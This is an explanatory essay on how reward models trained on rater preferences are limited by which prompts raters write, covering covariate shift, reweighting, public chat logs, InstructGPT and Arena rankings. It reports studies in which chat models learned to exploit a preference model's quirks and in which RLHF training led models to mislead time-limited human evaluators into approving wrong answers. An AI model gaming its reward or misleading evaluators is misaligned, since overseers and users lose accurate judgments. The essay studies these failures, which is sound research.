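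The other categories of the preference data could include long documents, but not many. Prompts averaged 44.5 tokens, so at most 3.2% could have 1,400 tokens or more, even if all the rest were empty (44.5 / 1,400 = 0.032). The same calculation gives limits of 2.2% for Llama 2 and 1.3% for Anthropic's helpfulness data. The real shares must be well below these limits, because the other prompts were not empty. In ShareGPT, about 5% of prompts were longer than 1,400 tokens according to *CASTILLO*, though people may be more likely to share their longer conversations. The comparison also assumes that Meta counted pasted text as part of the prompt.

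A prompt of 1,400 tokens takes between four and five minutes to read, which is tiresome for a rater with a queue of comparisons but still practical. The two-hour calculation explains why raters rarely judge answers about whole books or case files, but it is a weaker explanation for the shortage of prompts with a two-page letter attached.

The shortage may also matter less than its size suggests. Only 0.11% of the fine-tuning examples were long, but they contained about 5% of all the text. Meta tested different mixtures and found that about 0.1% gave the best results across short and long tasks. It then trained the model on preferences over short prompts alone, using a method that learns directly from the pairs, and performance on long-document benchmarks did not suffer. Meta says this holds as long as the earlier fine-tuning has already made the model good at long documents. Benchmarks also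 may not capture everything a tenant would care about in a summary of her lease.

### Pay, boredom and weak models

Difficult prompts may be scarce for reasons other than raters' lack of expertise. Pay per task is a strong explanation for the lack of long documents, but a weaker one for short prompts in general, because OpenAssistant's unpaid volunteers wrote messages averaging 33 tokens, compared with 31 for the raters who worked on Llama 2.

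Participation in SEAL Showdown, the comparison system behind Scale's figures, is also "voluntary and unpaid", a Scale product manager told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025). Contributors use the application for their own work and private life. Even so, Scale AI found that most of their prompts scored 3 or lower on a five-point difficulty scale, meaning that someone with a high-school or undergraduate education could solve them. These scores also came from a language model.

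The effect of boredom is harder to assess. In OpenAssistant's survey, 41% of respondents agreed that the tasks were repetitive and 21% disagreed, while 62% found the work enjoyable. The questions covered all the tasks, including rating and ranking, and nobody compared the bored volunteers' prompts with the others'. A bored rater might type the first thing that comes to mind or look for an unusual subject to pass the time. Boredom could explain careless prompts without explaining why they would be about recipes rather than tax law.

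The weakness of early models probably mattered more. There was little point in asking a 2022 model for a difficult legal analysis if both replies would be useless. Meta accordingly told Llama 2's first raters to write simple prompts. Llama 2 could also handle only about 4,000 tokens, so a 37,000-token document would not have fit. The easy prompts in these older datasets may reflect the models' limits as much as the raters'.

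Users of models at that time also sent simple prompts. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), a collection of a million real conversations, proposed building a test from users' questions, but a language model first had to filter out the trivial and ambiguous ones.

By September 2025, users of Scale's application could talk to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and 88.6% of them had a college degree, but their prompts were still mostly easy. Weak models and a lack of education therefore can't be the main reason, and a dataset made up largely of easy prompts may fairly reflect what people ask. An expertise ceiling would show up in the remaining requests, such as the surgeon's and the lawyer's, whose absence is easy to miss in an average over all prompts.

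## What reward models learn from the narrower set of prompts

A reward model scores any answer it receives, even when its raters never wrote a similar prompt. It scores an answer about planning an operation just as it scores a recipe for chickpea stew, and the score doesn't show whether the training data included comparable prompts. The score's reliability depends on what the model learned from the prompts its raters did write.

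### Covariate shift

Training lowers the average loss over the pairs in the dataset, so the kinds of prompt raters write most often have the most influence on the reward model. Developers then use the model on a different mix of prompts. Statisticians call this mismatch covariate shift. The term applies when the right choice between two given answers stays the same and only the frequency of different prompts changes.

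In the invented dataset from earlier, everyday requests made up 91% of the prompts, technical ones 8% and long-document ones 1%, while real demand was 60%, 30% and 10%. Suppose the reward model picks the worse answer in 20% of everyday pairs, 30% of technical pairs and 40% of long-document pairs. Then

error on the raters' prompts = 0.91 × 20% + 0.08 × 30% + 0.01 × 40% = 21%

error in real use = 0.60 × 20% + 0.30 × 30% + 0.10 × 40% = 25%

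Developers usually test a reward model on pairs they kept out of training. For *Llama 2*, Meta held back 1,000 examples from each weekly batch. This kind of test catches a model that has memorized its training pairs. In the invented example, it would show an error rate of 21%, because the same raters wrote the held-out prompts and the training prompts. The four-point gap understates the problem for someone who uses the model only for leases and case files, who would face an error rate of 40%.

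The usual test also treats the rater's choice as correct. If a rater preferred the reassuring answer about the antibiotic, a reward model that scores that answer higher is marked correct.

Meta also tested other developers' reward models on several datasets, which gives an idea of how far accuracy can fall outside the data a model was trained on. The figures are the percentage of pairs on which each model agreed with the recorded choice, where guessing would give 50%.

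| Reward model | Stanford forum posts | Anthropic helpfulness | Meta helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL | 75.7 | 66.8 | 52.8 |
| OpenAssistant | 55.0 | 67.7 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4, asked to pick the better answer | not reported | not reported | 58.6 |
| Meta's helpfulness model | 80.0 | 72.0 | 63.2 |

The Stanford team trained SteamSHP-XL largely on those forum posts. Its accuracy was 75.7% on them but only 52.8% on Meta's conversations, little better than chance. Covariate shift can't explain the whole drop. Meta's own model reached only 63.2% on Meta's data, so those pairs must be harder to judge. Meta's model was also much larger, and its training data included some of the public datasets. Still, a developer who had tested SteamSHP-XL only on the forum posts would have had no warning that it would do so poorly on Meta's conversations.

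Bai and colleagues found that preference models (their name for reward models) trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. This goes beyond covariate shift, because the standard for a good answer changed along with the prompts. For example, a full and obliging reply is good when someone wants a recipe but bad when someone wants to rob a bank.

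### Giving rare prompts more weight

A developer who knows the real mix of prompts can correct for the shift by weighting the training pairs. The weight for each kind of request is its share of real demand divided by its share of the dataset. In the invented example, the weights are about 0.7 for everyday prompts, 3.9 for technical ones and 9.5 for long documents. Applying the same weights to the held-out test would correct its result to 25%.

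The price is that a few pairs come to matter a great deal. Only 5 of the 473 prompts in the example involved long documents. After weighting, each of them accounts for 2% of the total, where before it accounted for 0.2%. If one rater skipped half the lease and chose the worse summary, her mistake now has more than nine times its former influence. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

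effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size for these prompts is 473² / 1,193, or about 188, so the weighted dataset is roughly as informative as 188 prompts in the right proportions.

The website LMArena (formerly LMSYS's Chatbot Arena, now Arena) ran into this problem. Some models take part in far more of its public votes than others. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it began giving more weight to comparisons involving the models that appeared less often. The scores became more variable, the margins of error widened, and more models tied. LMArena weighted by model, but the same arithmetic applies to weighting by kind of prompt.

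Weighting can't help with a kind of request that nobody wrote, because there is no pair to weight. Such a gap can exist even in a category that seems to have enough prompts. If all 36 technical prompts in the example asked for short Python loops, the reward model would learn more about loops from a weight of 3.9, but nothing about why Kubernetes ignores a shutdown signal.

A developer can at least try to find the gaps in the dataset. Bai and colleagues used software that measures how unlike the training data a request is, and found that it could reject most strange and harmful requests. The same method could flag an antibiotic question with no close match in the dataset. The developer would then know that the score was a guess, though someone would still have to supply the missing comparison.

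### Cues that work on easy prompts

The error rates of 20%, 30% and 40% were assumptions. They would be wrong if a reward model that had learned to judge recipes could judge drug interactions equally well. One reason to doubt such transfer is that a reward model can make the right choices in training for the wrong reasons.

Suppose that in 80% of everyday pairs, the better answer is also the more confident one, because a chat model with a good recipe gives quantities and times. The reward model could learn to assess whether the steps make sense, or it could just learn to favour confidence, which would give it an error rate of 20%, the same as in the example. On drug interactions, a confident answer might be wrong as often as it is right, which would raise the error rate to 50%. If the better answer usually hedges, the error rate would be above 50%, which is worse than guessing.

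Correcting a reward model's tendency to favor confident answers would require pairs in which the confident answer loses. Raters can only provide these pairs if they know enough to see why that answer is worse, so the expertise ceiling applies here too. Fluency, length and tidy formatting can mislead in the same way. Each is a fair sign of quality on prompts where raters can also check the substance, but nobody finds out how poor a sign it is on prompts where they can't.

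Bai and colleagues found a small example of this when they tested their preference models on comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models got 86% right, compared with the 75% average that a Google team had reported for humans. But they were confidently wrong on three comparisons. In all three, the better reply was to admit not knowing, while the worse one sounded thorough and sophisticated but contained misleading information.

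In the worst of the three, someone asks how a US presidential election works. One reply is an apology for not knowing, with a suggestion to search Google. The other includes a claim to have looked the answer up on a government website and a fluent explanation of the Electoral College, but it gives the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250. There are 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270. The preference models strongly favoured the second reply.

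The example is decent evidence that a reward model can overrate a polished but flawed answer, but it doesn't establish that missing expert prompts are the cause. Researchers had written the bad reply by hand, while the preference models had trained only on replies from language models. Bai and colleagues thought the reply was probably outside the training distribution for that reason, and concluded that the models were not robust against deliberate attempts to fool them. The question also didn't require expert raters, since any of Anthropic's American crowdworkers could have checked the number of electors in a minute. Some people might even prefer the flawed paragraph, which gets the broad idea across, to a reply that teaches them nothing.

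Newer chat models have a related weakness: they can treat nonsensical questions as if they made sense. *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026), a talk by an Arena employee, described a test with about 155 such questions. One was how much of the variation in how often a team releases software comes from its indentation style and how much from the length of its variable names. A Claude Sonnet model answered that nobody could meaningfully measure this. A Gemini model objected at first, then argued that both were strong indicators of a team's engineering culture. The GPT and Gemini models tested accepted the nonsense about half the time, and letting a model reason for longer sometimes made its answers worse.

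Gostev suspects that developers trained these models heavily to solve problems and rarely to decline them. The expertise ceiling may also contribute. A rater who knows no statistics can't tell a nonsensical question about variance from a difficult one, and will probably prefer a reply that answers it. But a modern chat model goes through so many kinds of training that its behaviour is weak evidence about any one reward model.

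### High scores

Reinforcement learning pushes the chat model toward the replies that the reward model scores highest, so the reward model's mistakes on those replies do the most harm. Bai and colleagues tested the reward model on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggested that excellent replies may be harder to tell apart, that the dataset contains few of them, and that two high-scoring replies will usually have similar scores. An expertise ceiling would make excellent replies harder to tell apart, but so would many other things, and two high-scoring replies would usually have similar scores even if every rater were an expert.

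They also tested whether a chat model could learn to exploit a preference model's quirks. They split their data in half and trained a preference model on each half. Then they trained a chat model to score well with one preference model and used the other to check its replies. The two gave broadly similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the preference model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the chat model had learned to exploit its quirks.

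Checking whether preference models trained on two halves of the data agree can reveal only faults that the halves don't share. The same workers wrote the prompts in both halves, so both may lack comparisons about a topic such as drug interactions. Both models may then favour the confident answer on that topic, and their agreement will make it seem reliable even if it is wrong.

*Llama 2* warns that reward models can quickly lose accuracy without fresh comparisons of answers from each new version of the chat model. These comparisons help a reward model judge new kinds of answers, but they help with new kinds of prompts only if someone writes such prompts.

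### Near-ties in Llama 2

Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with raters' choices much more often when they had recorded a strong preference.

| Rater's preference | Agreement on Meta's helpfulness data |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

As near-ties became more common in Meta's later batches, a growing share of the new data consisted of comparisons on which the reward model was barely more accurate than chance.

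In *Llama 2*, Meta argues that a reward model's accuracy matters most on clearly different answers. This is right if the near-ties are real ties, since it doesn't matter which of two equally good recipes the model prefers. The argument is less reassuring if some near-ties include a dangerous answer that the raters couldn't spot. Meta also moved to more complex prompts over the same period, which makes it harder to tell which is the case. If Meta had given some raters the same prompts in every batch, a rise in near-ties on those prompts would have suggested that the answers were getting better.

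Meta also made the raters' confidence count in training. It subtracted a margin, m, from the difference between the scores:

loss = -ln(1 / (1 + exp(-(r_chosen - r_rejected - m))))

In one version, the margin m was 3 when the rater had found an answer significantly better and 0 when the rater was unsure. If the chosen answer is one point ahead, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 2.13 with a margin of 3, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Agreement on the clearest pairs rose from 79.1% to 80.7%, while agreement on the near-ties slipped from 54.5% to 54.3%. These changes are small, but the method gives more weight to the differences that raters felt sure about, including any cases where they confidently preferred a dangerous answer.

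### Expert prompts on Arena

Public leaderboards are another way to see how much the mix of prompts matters. On LMArena, the public's votes determine each model's score, much as raters' choices determine the scores of answers. In November 2025 the site added Arena Expert, a separate ranking of models on expert prompts.

LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared the rankings of 139 models on general and expert prompts, using data from December 1, 2025. On general prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 and Grok 4.1 scored 1465. On expert prompts, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. Under the usual formula for such scores, a model with a lead of D points wins a share 1 / (1 + 10^(-D/400)) of the votes. The two models would therefore be nearly even on general prompts, with Grok winning 50.7% of the contests between them, but Opus would win about 65% of the contests on expert prompts.

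This pair is an extreme case, because Opus gained 85 points on expert prompts, more than any other model. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points, while the rest lost a median of 9. That 24-point difference corresponds to winning about 53% of the votes. LMArena adjusted the scores for style, so longer or more neatly formatted answers probably don't explain the result.

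Arena's descriptions of expert prompts seem to differ on whether the prompt or the person is expert. At launch, Arena described the prompts as "expert-level problems, drawn from real work". The December analysis instead refers to the hardest prompts from expert users, and a help page by Arena (2026) to prompts "created by expert contributors". Gostev started with nearly six million prompts, selected the expert ones and kept those that had gone to two of the top 25 models, which left about 40,000. This suggests that Arena selects from prompts its users have already sent rather than recruiting experts to write them.

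The reversal between Opus and Grok could come from the questions or from the people voting. Users vote on answers to their own prompts, so a ranking based on experts' votes changes both the questions and the voters. There is some evidence for each explanation. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of LMArena's data, sorted the prompts by subject into 400 groups and then into broader categories. It found that the models' relative performance varied between categories, and that Claude models did better than usual in the category whose ranking differed most from the overall one. But different subjects attract different people, so these differences could also come from the voters. Scale AI found that profession predicts votes even within a topic, which points toward the voters, although its topics were broad.

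To separate the two, experts and other users would have to judge the same pair of answers. LMArena already does something similar for video, letting several people vote on the same pair of clips. Since August 2025, it has kept a separate ranking based only on votes from the person who wrote the prompt. A version for medical questions, in which a pharmacist and a layperson read the same two answers, would be much more informative than another expert leaderboard.

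A choice between two answers also does not show whether either was good. Arena's users can mark both as bad, and Gostev reported that they did so in about 9% of recent votes between top models, compared with 17–20% before reasoning models arrived. The figure for expert software prompts fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026. Medicine, finance and law improved less, as one would expect if developers had few good comparisons in those fields. Gostev mentioned a lack of training focus as one possible reason, though he did not claim expertise in them. He also cautioned that users now send harder prompts.

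### Whether easy data can be enough

The narrower set of prompts may matter less than it seems to, because a reward model begins as a language model that has already been trained on a great deal of pharmacology, law and Kubernetes documentation. Meta started its reward models from its chat models so that they would have the chat models' knowledge. The raters' comparisons may only have to teach the reward model to prefer correct answers, rather than teach it facts, and prompts about recipes might be enough for that.

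Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found strong support for this view in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They trained language models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, using questions that ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. These models often did about as well on the hard questions as models trained on hard questions. The researchers also pointed out that hard questions cost more to label and that people label them less accurately, so a developer who cares only about hard questions may still do better to buy easy data.

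Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for models that judge answers, which is closer to the problem here. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, they trained an evaluator with human supervision on the easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, then used it to score solutions to the harder levels. Its scores helped other models solve these harder problems without any human supervision on them.

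In both experiments, though, the labels on the easy questions were tied to correctness. A third-grade science question has a right answer, and the label doesn't depend on how confident an answer sounds. Preference labels also reflect style, friendliness and length. A reward model trained on them could learn to reward any of these qualities, and we can't tell from the experiments which ones it would still reward on hard prompts.

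Some of Anthropic's results are encouraging on this point because they come from ordinary preference data. Bai and colleagues found that training a coding model on feedback about everyday conversation improved its programming, presumably because it became better at following instructions. Their largest preference model also agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it had learned from the crowdworkers.

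A reward model can be more accurate than its raters because it averages over them. Suppose 60% of raters would choose the better of two answers. Each rater has a 40% chance of being wrong, but a reward model that learns the majority preference will score the better answer higher every time. If only 40% would choose the better answer, because the other one sounds more authoritative, the model will always score the worse answer higher. Averaging removes the mistakes that raters make at random but preserves the ones they share. For the antibiotic question, shared mistakes seem the greater danger.

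Later results are less optimistic. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked the examples in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had done on them. Training on only easy or only hard examples did not consistently improve performance across the whole range of difficulty. The findings may differ partly because the studies used different measures of difficulty. Hase and colleagues relied mostly on human measures, such as school grade, while this study used difficulty for models. A language model can easily answer some organic chemistry questions that most raters can't. The expertise ceiling concerns what people can judge, so the human measures, which gave the more optimistic results, fit it better.

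Adding difficult comparisons can make a model worse. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained four chat models directly on preference pairs and found that dropping the most difficult pairs raised win rates on a standard test by 9–16%. Larger models could learn from harder pairs. The study defined difficulty as how hard a pair was for a model to learn, and a pair that is easy for a model to learn may still be impossible for a rater to judge. Still, a developer who responds to an expertise ceiling by adding the hardest questions available could end up with a worse model.

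### Tests on correctness and on long documents

A direct way to test whether a reward model has learned more than style is to have it choose between two similar answers, one of which is wrong. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) did this with difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Both answers in a pair came from the same model, so fluency and tone offered few clues about which was correct. When the test appeared, GPT-4o and several other strong models judged the pairs only slightly better than chance. In 2025, reward models trained on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference reached 73.7%. However, the test uses questions whose answers can be confirmed by software or an answer key, so it doesn't measure how well reward models judge advice that can't be checked this way, such as whether to sign a lease.

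The older datasets offer little evidence about long documents. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models were slightly more accurate on the first exchange of a conversation and that accuracy stayed nearly constant after that. But the conversations were short. By Meta's count, a whole example in Anthropic's helpfulness data, including the earlier exchanges, averaged about 250 tokens, or less than a page.

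*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on far longer material, using a benchmark that measures whether an answer agrees with its source text. Even the best reward models were fragile. They tended to judge an answer by its general qualities and neglect whether the document supported it. After extra training on long material, a model with 8 billion parameters outperformed reward models with around 70 billion. Size therefore can't have been the main obstacle for the larger models, which had lacked suitable examples.

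This is consistent with Meta's finding that Llama 3 kept its long-document skills after preference training on short prompts, because Meta measured the chat model, which can keep a skill from earlier training that its preference data never exercised. A reward model, however, has only its own training to rely on when it compares two summaries of a 60-page lease.

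## Using prompts collected from real users

Real users, such as a tenant with a lease to sign, ask questions because they need the answers, regardless of how easily they can judge them. Developers can therefore try to fill the gaps in rater-written data by collecting these users' prompts and having raters compare the responses. Raters still have to judge the responses, even though they no longer choose the subjects.

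### An older lesson from reading tests

Researchers who test whether software can understand a text faced a similar choice years before ChatGPT. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers read a Wikipedia paragraph, write up to five questions about it and highlight each answer. The researchers encouraged hard questions and blocked copying and pasting so that workers would use their own words, but the paragraph had to contain the answer to every question. One paragraph gave oxygen's share of the atmosphere, so a worker could easily write a question about that. The same paragraph contained nothing about whether pure oxygen is safe to breathe, so that question, which a diver might want answered, could not be included.

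According to *Span Selection Pre-training for Question Answering* (2019), Google's Natural Questions dataset contains over 300,000 queries that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia article among the top results. Crowdworkers then looked for the answer in the article and highlighted it if they found one. Using real queries removes some of what the paper calls the "observational bias" of SQuAD's questions.

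Using real users' prompts also makes it harder for annotators to agree. For *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), researchers took queries that crowdworkers had unanimously marked as unanswerable and classified the reasons. At first the researchers agreed on only about 70% of them. After they discussed the common confusions, agreement on new queries rose above 90%, so unclear categories had caused much of the disagreement.

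The comparison with preference data is imperfect. Raters write prompts for a chat model before seeing its answers, so they should favor answerable questions less than SQuAD's question writers did. Natural Questions also filters queries by whether they bring up a Wikipedia article, and a query about one tenant's lease is unlikely to bring up an article that answers it.

### How InstructGPT changed its source of prompts

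OpenAI's InstructGPT project, from 2022, used both kinds of prompt. The company couldn't begin with its customers' requests, because people seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues therefore asked their raters to write three kinds of prompt:

- Plain prompts could be about any task, as long as the tasks were varied.
- Few-shot prompts combined an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets labelled by mood.
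- Use-case prompts matched the purposes that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's models.

Prompts written by the raters helped train the first InstructGPT models. Customers then tried the models on OpenAI's Playground web page, where the company repeatedly notified them that it could train on their data. The customers' prompts soon outnumbered the raters' in two of the three stages of training.

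| Stage | Prompts from raters | Prompts from customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

OpenAI accepted at most about 200 prompts from any one organization. Without a cap, a company testing a hotel-booking assistant could have filled the dataset with thousands of similar requests. Most customers contributed far fewer than the limit. The reward model's training data contained an average of 5.35 prompts per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers. By comparison, Anthropic got about 80% of its early data from roughly 20 people.

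OpenAI also placed each organization's prompts entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. If the hotel company's requests had appeared in both, the reward model could have done well on the test because it had been trained on nearly the same prompts. Splitting by organization tests the model on customers whose prompts were not in the training data, which is stricter than holding back some prompts from the same customers.

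To check whether the reward model had merely learned the habits of particular raters, OpenAI trained it on the choices of four-fifths of the raters and tested it on those of the rest. It predicted the new raters' choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters it had trained on. The model had mostly learned preferences that raters share, which would include their shared mistakes, so the check doesn't show whether the raters were right.

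### Long prompts from templates

In the supervised data, the raters' prompts averaged 437 tokens, while the customers' prompts averaged 153. In the public datasets, by contrast, raters wrote some of the shortest prompts.

The few-shot templates probably account for much of the difference. If a rater wrote an instruction and six labelled tweets, OpenAI could turn them into six prompts, each asking for the mood of one tweet and including the other five with their labels. This made the prompts longer without making the tasks harder to judge. It also increased their number, so the 11,295 prompts from raters represent fewer than 11,295 separate ideas.

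### Whether the prompts had to come from customers

One of OpenAI's comparisons suggests that the mix of prompts matters a good deal. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of academic language tasks, and tested the resulting models on customers' prompts. Raters preferred OpenAI's own supervised model to the FLAN version about 70% of the time and to the T0 version about 73% of the time.

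Ouyang and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the expertise ceiling. Academic datasets favour tasks that software can score easily, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The people who built the datasets left out work that is hard to grade, much as a rater might.

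However, OpenAI trained its supervised model mostly on prompts from raters, so the model's success is weak evidence that prompts must come from users. Telling raters what users want may be enough, at least for everyday writing. The comparison also favoured OpenAI's model, because the same team of contractors wrote its training answers and judged the results.

OpenAI's customers were a narrow group too. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. The researchers used no data from customers' finished products. About 96% of the prompts were in English, and none was longer than 2,048 tokens (about 1,500 words), which ruled out long documents such as a 60-page lease.

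### Who appears in public chat logs

*WildVis* (2024), a paper on software for exploring public chat logs, points out that outside researchers can't see most companies' logs. These researchers rely heavily on a few public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M.

Prompts collected from real users contain requests that a rater would be unlikely to invent. One WildChat user asked why an invoice was missing from a revenue report in Zuora, a billing program. To measure the range of requests, Zhao and colleagues trained a language model on each of several datasets and tested how well it predicted the prompts in the others. The model trained on WildChat predicted the prompts in OpenAssistant and ShareGPT better than any other model except the one trained on the dataset being tested. WildChat therefore seems to include most of the kinds of request that OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote.

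A log of real users' prompts can cover many subjects and still have them in the wrong proportions. WildChat's chatbot was on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and people shared links to it on Reddit. It required no account, which Zhao and colleagues think may have attracted people who wanted to avoid registering. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, compared with 0.53% in OpenAssistant. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) is too generous when it describes WildChat as covering "the full range of how people actually use AI", and it removed adversarial and explicit conversations before drawing its own sample.

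LMSYS-Chat-1M came mostly from hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. People testing a chatbot have much the same reason as raters to ask things they can check, so the expertise ceiling may apply to some of these prompts too, even though nobody was paid to write them.

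The logs also differ in what users ask about. *WildVis* found a distinct group of conversations about writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat, and one about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Most of the questions in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* concerned coding and software, compared with 6.7% of the opening prompts in WildChat's English sample, but scripts may have submitted some of the LMSYS prompts in bulk. WildChat's later data have a similar problem. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily traffic and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the non-conversational activity.

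A developer who corrects for covariate shift needs to know the real mix of prompts, and would calculate very different weights from these two logs. More recent figures don't settle what the real mix is. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, 25.8% of prompts involved coding, 13.5% were long and 37.3% were hard (the categories overlap). A language model assigned the "hard" label, and in a small test it missed about 40% of the prompts that a panel of stronger models labeled hard, so the true share may be higher.

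### Work that stays out of the logs

WildChat's users had to agree twice before they could start, the second time specifically to the publication of their data. A tenant might accept this for her own lease, but a lawyer shouldn't accept it for a client's contract, and a hospital doctor certainly shouldn't accept it for a patient's records. The same applies to sharing a conversation on ShareGPT.

Privacy filters remove more. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* tried to delete every conversation that contained personally identifiable information, which would include most conversations with a pasted lease. Zhao and colleagues kept such conversations but removed names, phone numbers and similar details. This preserves the request, but a rater may struggle to tell which party to a contract owes what.

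Public logs, like rater-written data, are therefore likely to contain few professional documents. A company with its own chatbot can see requests that would never reach a public log, but it still needs permission to use them and people who are allowed to read them.

### Judging a stranger's question

Suppose the question about the blood thinner and the antibiotic does arrive from a customer, and goes to a rater with no medical training.

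OpenAI generally told its raters to skip comparisons if they lacked the necessary expertise. This was sensible, since a guess would add a worthless label. But when raters skip questions about drug interactions, the reward model learns nothing about that subject. The raters' expertise therefore still limits which prompts get judged, even though it had no effect on which prompts users submitted.

A skipped prompt is more useful than a prompt nobody wrote, because the developer knows it exists. *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (2021) used a similar arrangement. People wrote questions after seeing a paper's title and abstract, and others answered them using the full text, skipping any they didn't feel comfortable answering. A developer can use a list of skipped questions to identify fairly precisely which experts to look for.

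Raters who don't skip may still judge badly. OpenAI chose its raters partly for their ability to recognize sensitive content and partly for their agreement with its researchers, neither of which requires knowing pharmacology. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. To save money, it had only one person judge most comparisons, so it couldn't use disagreement between raters to find the guesses.

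Raters also have to work out what the customer meant. They marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of OpenAI's test prompts. WildChat has many such messages, including "make a ceer model" and an unfinished remark about buying a junkyard car that hadn't run since 1975. The people who wrote these could probably have said at once which answer was more useful. LMArena's voters have that advantage because they judge answers to their own prompts, though they may have asked because they didn't know the answer.

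### Evaluators with three minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge difficult answers and what happens when a model trains on signals based on human judgment. It used existing test questions with known answers, so raters' choice of subjects can't explain the results.

In one task, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after RLHF, without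 knowing which version had written them.

The researchers trained the passage model in two ways, with a different reward model each time. One reward model was trained on people's untimed judgments of similar arguments, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programs, the researchers rewarded passing two simple tests, to imitate how the students checked code.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers approved, before and after | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after |
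|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The figures for wrong answers cover only the questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Overall, approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the three experiments, while the share of correct answers barely changed. A developer who relied on the evaluators would have concluded that the models had improved.

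The evaluators were already struggling before the training. At 240 words a minute, a 5,000-token passage takes nearly 16 minutes to read, so a person can read about a fifth of it in three minutes. Random guessing would be wrong half the time on the passage task, so an error rate of 42.9% is poor, and 58.5% is worse than guessing.

Wen and colleagues found no sign that the evaluators had become careless. They used the full three minutes for both versions and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more mistakes after the training, so the result was not caused by a few gullible people. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for answers that were actually correct, it got more questions right and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was therefore the reward signals more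 than reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment is a limited guide to preference data. The models were small by current standards, with about 7 billion parameters. The evaluators marked single answers as right or wrong, while most raters compare two. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the evaluators' skill, so we can't tell how much better a specialist would have done. But the passage task required little specialist knowledge, which makes the result more worrying for long documents. Someone who is able to understand a lease can still approve a wrong answer about it if they don't have time to read the lease.

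### A missing comparison or a wrong one

A developer with a thousand customer questions about drug interactions but no pharmacists among its raters can either leave the questions out or accept unreliable labels. Which choice does more harm depends on why the raters make mistakes.

Suppose one rater in five knows the right answer to each question, and the other four guess at random. The right answer then gets 60% of the votes (20% from those who know and half of the remaining 80%). The labels would be expensive for the information they provide, but worth having, because averaging removes the random mistakes.

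Suppose that the four who don't know always choose the more polished answer, which is right in half of the pairs. When it is right, everyone chooses it. When it is wrong, only 20% choose the correct answer. The labels are again 60% accurate, the average of 100% and 20%. But a reward model that learns the majority's choice will always prefer the more polished answer, so it will be right only half the time, and more labels would only make it more confident.

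In the earlier invented example, a reward model trained on few technical prompts still chose the better answer in 70% of technical pairs. If it did as well on drug interactions without any labels on that topic, adding the second set of labels would make it worse. But if it had already learned from recipe prompts to favour polish, the new labels would do little further damage.

To choose between the two errors, the developer therefore needs to know both how accurate the labels are and whether the mistakes point in the same direction. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that the direction can change during training. On the passage questions, evaluators rejected most wrong answers at first but approved most wrong answers later. Even with the same prompts and raters, labeling could be useful on an early model's answers and harmful on a later model's.

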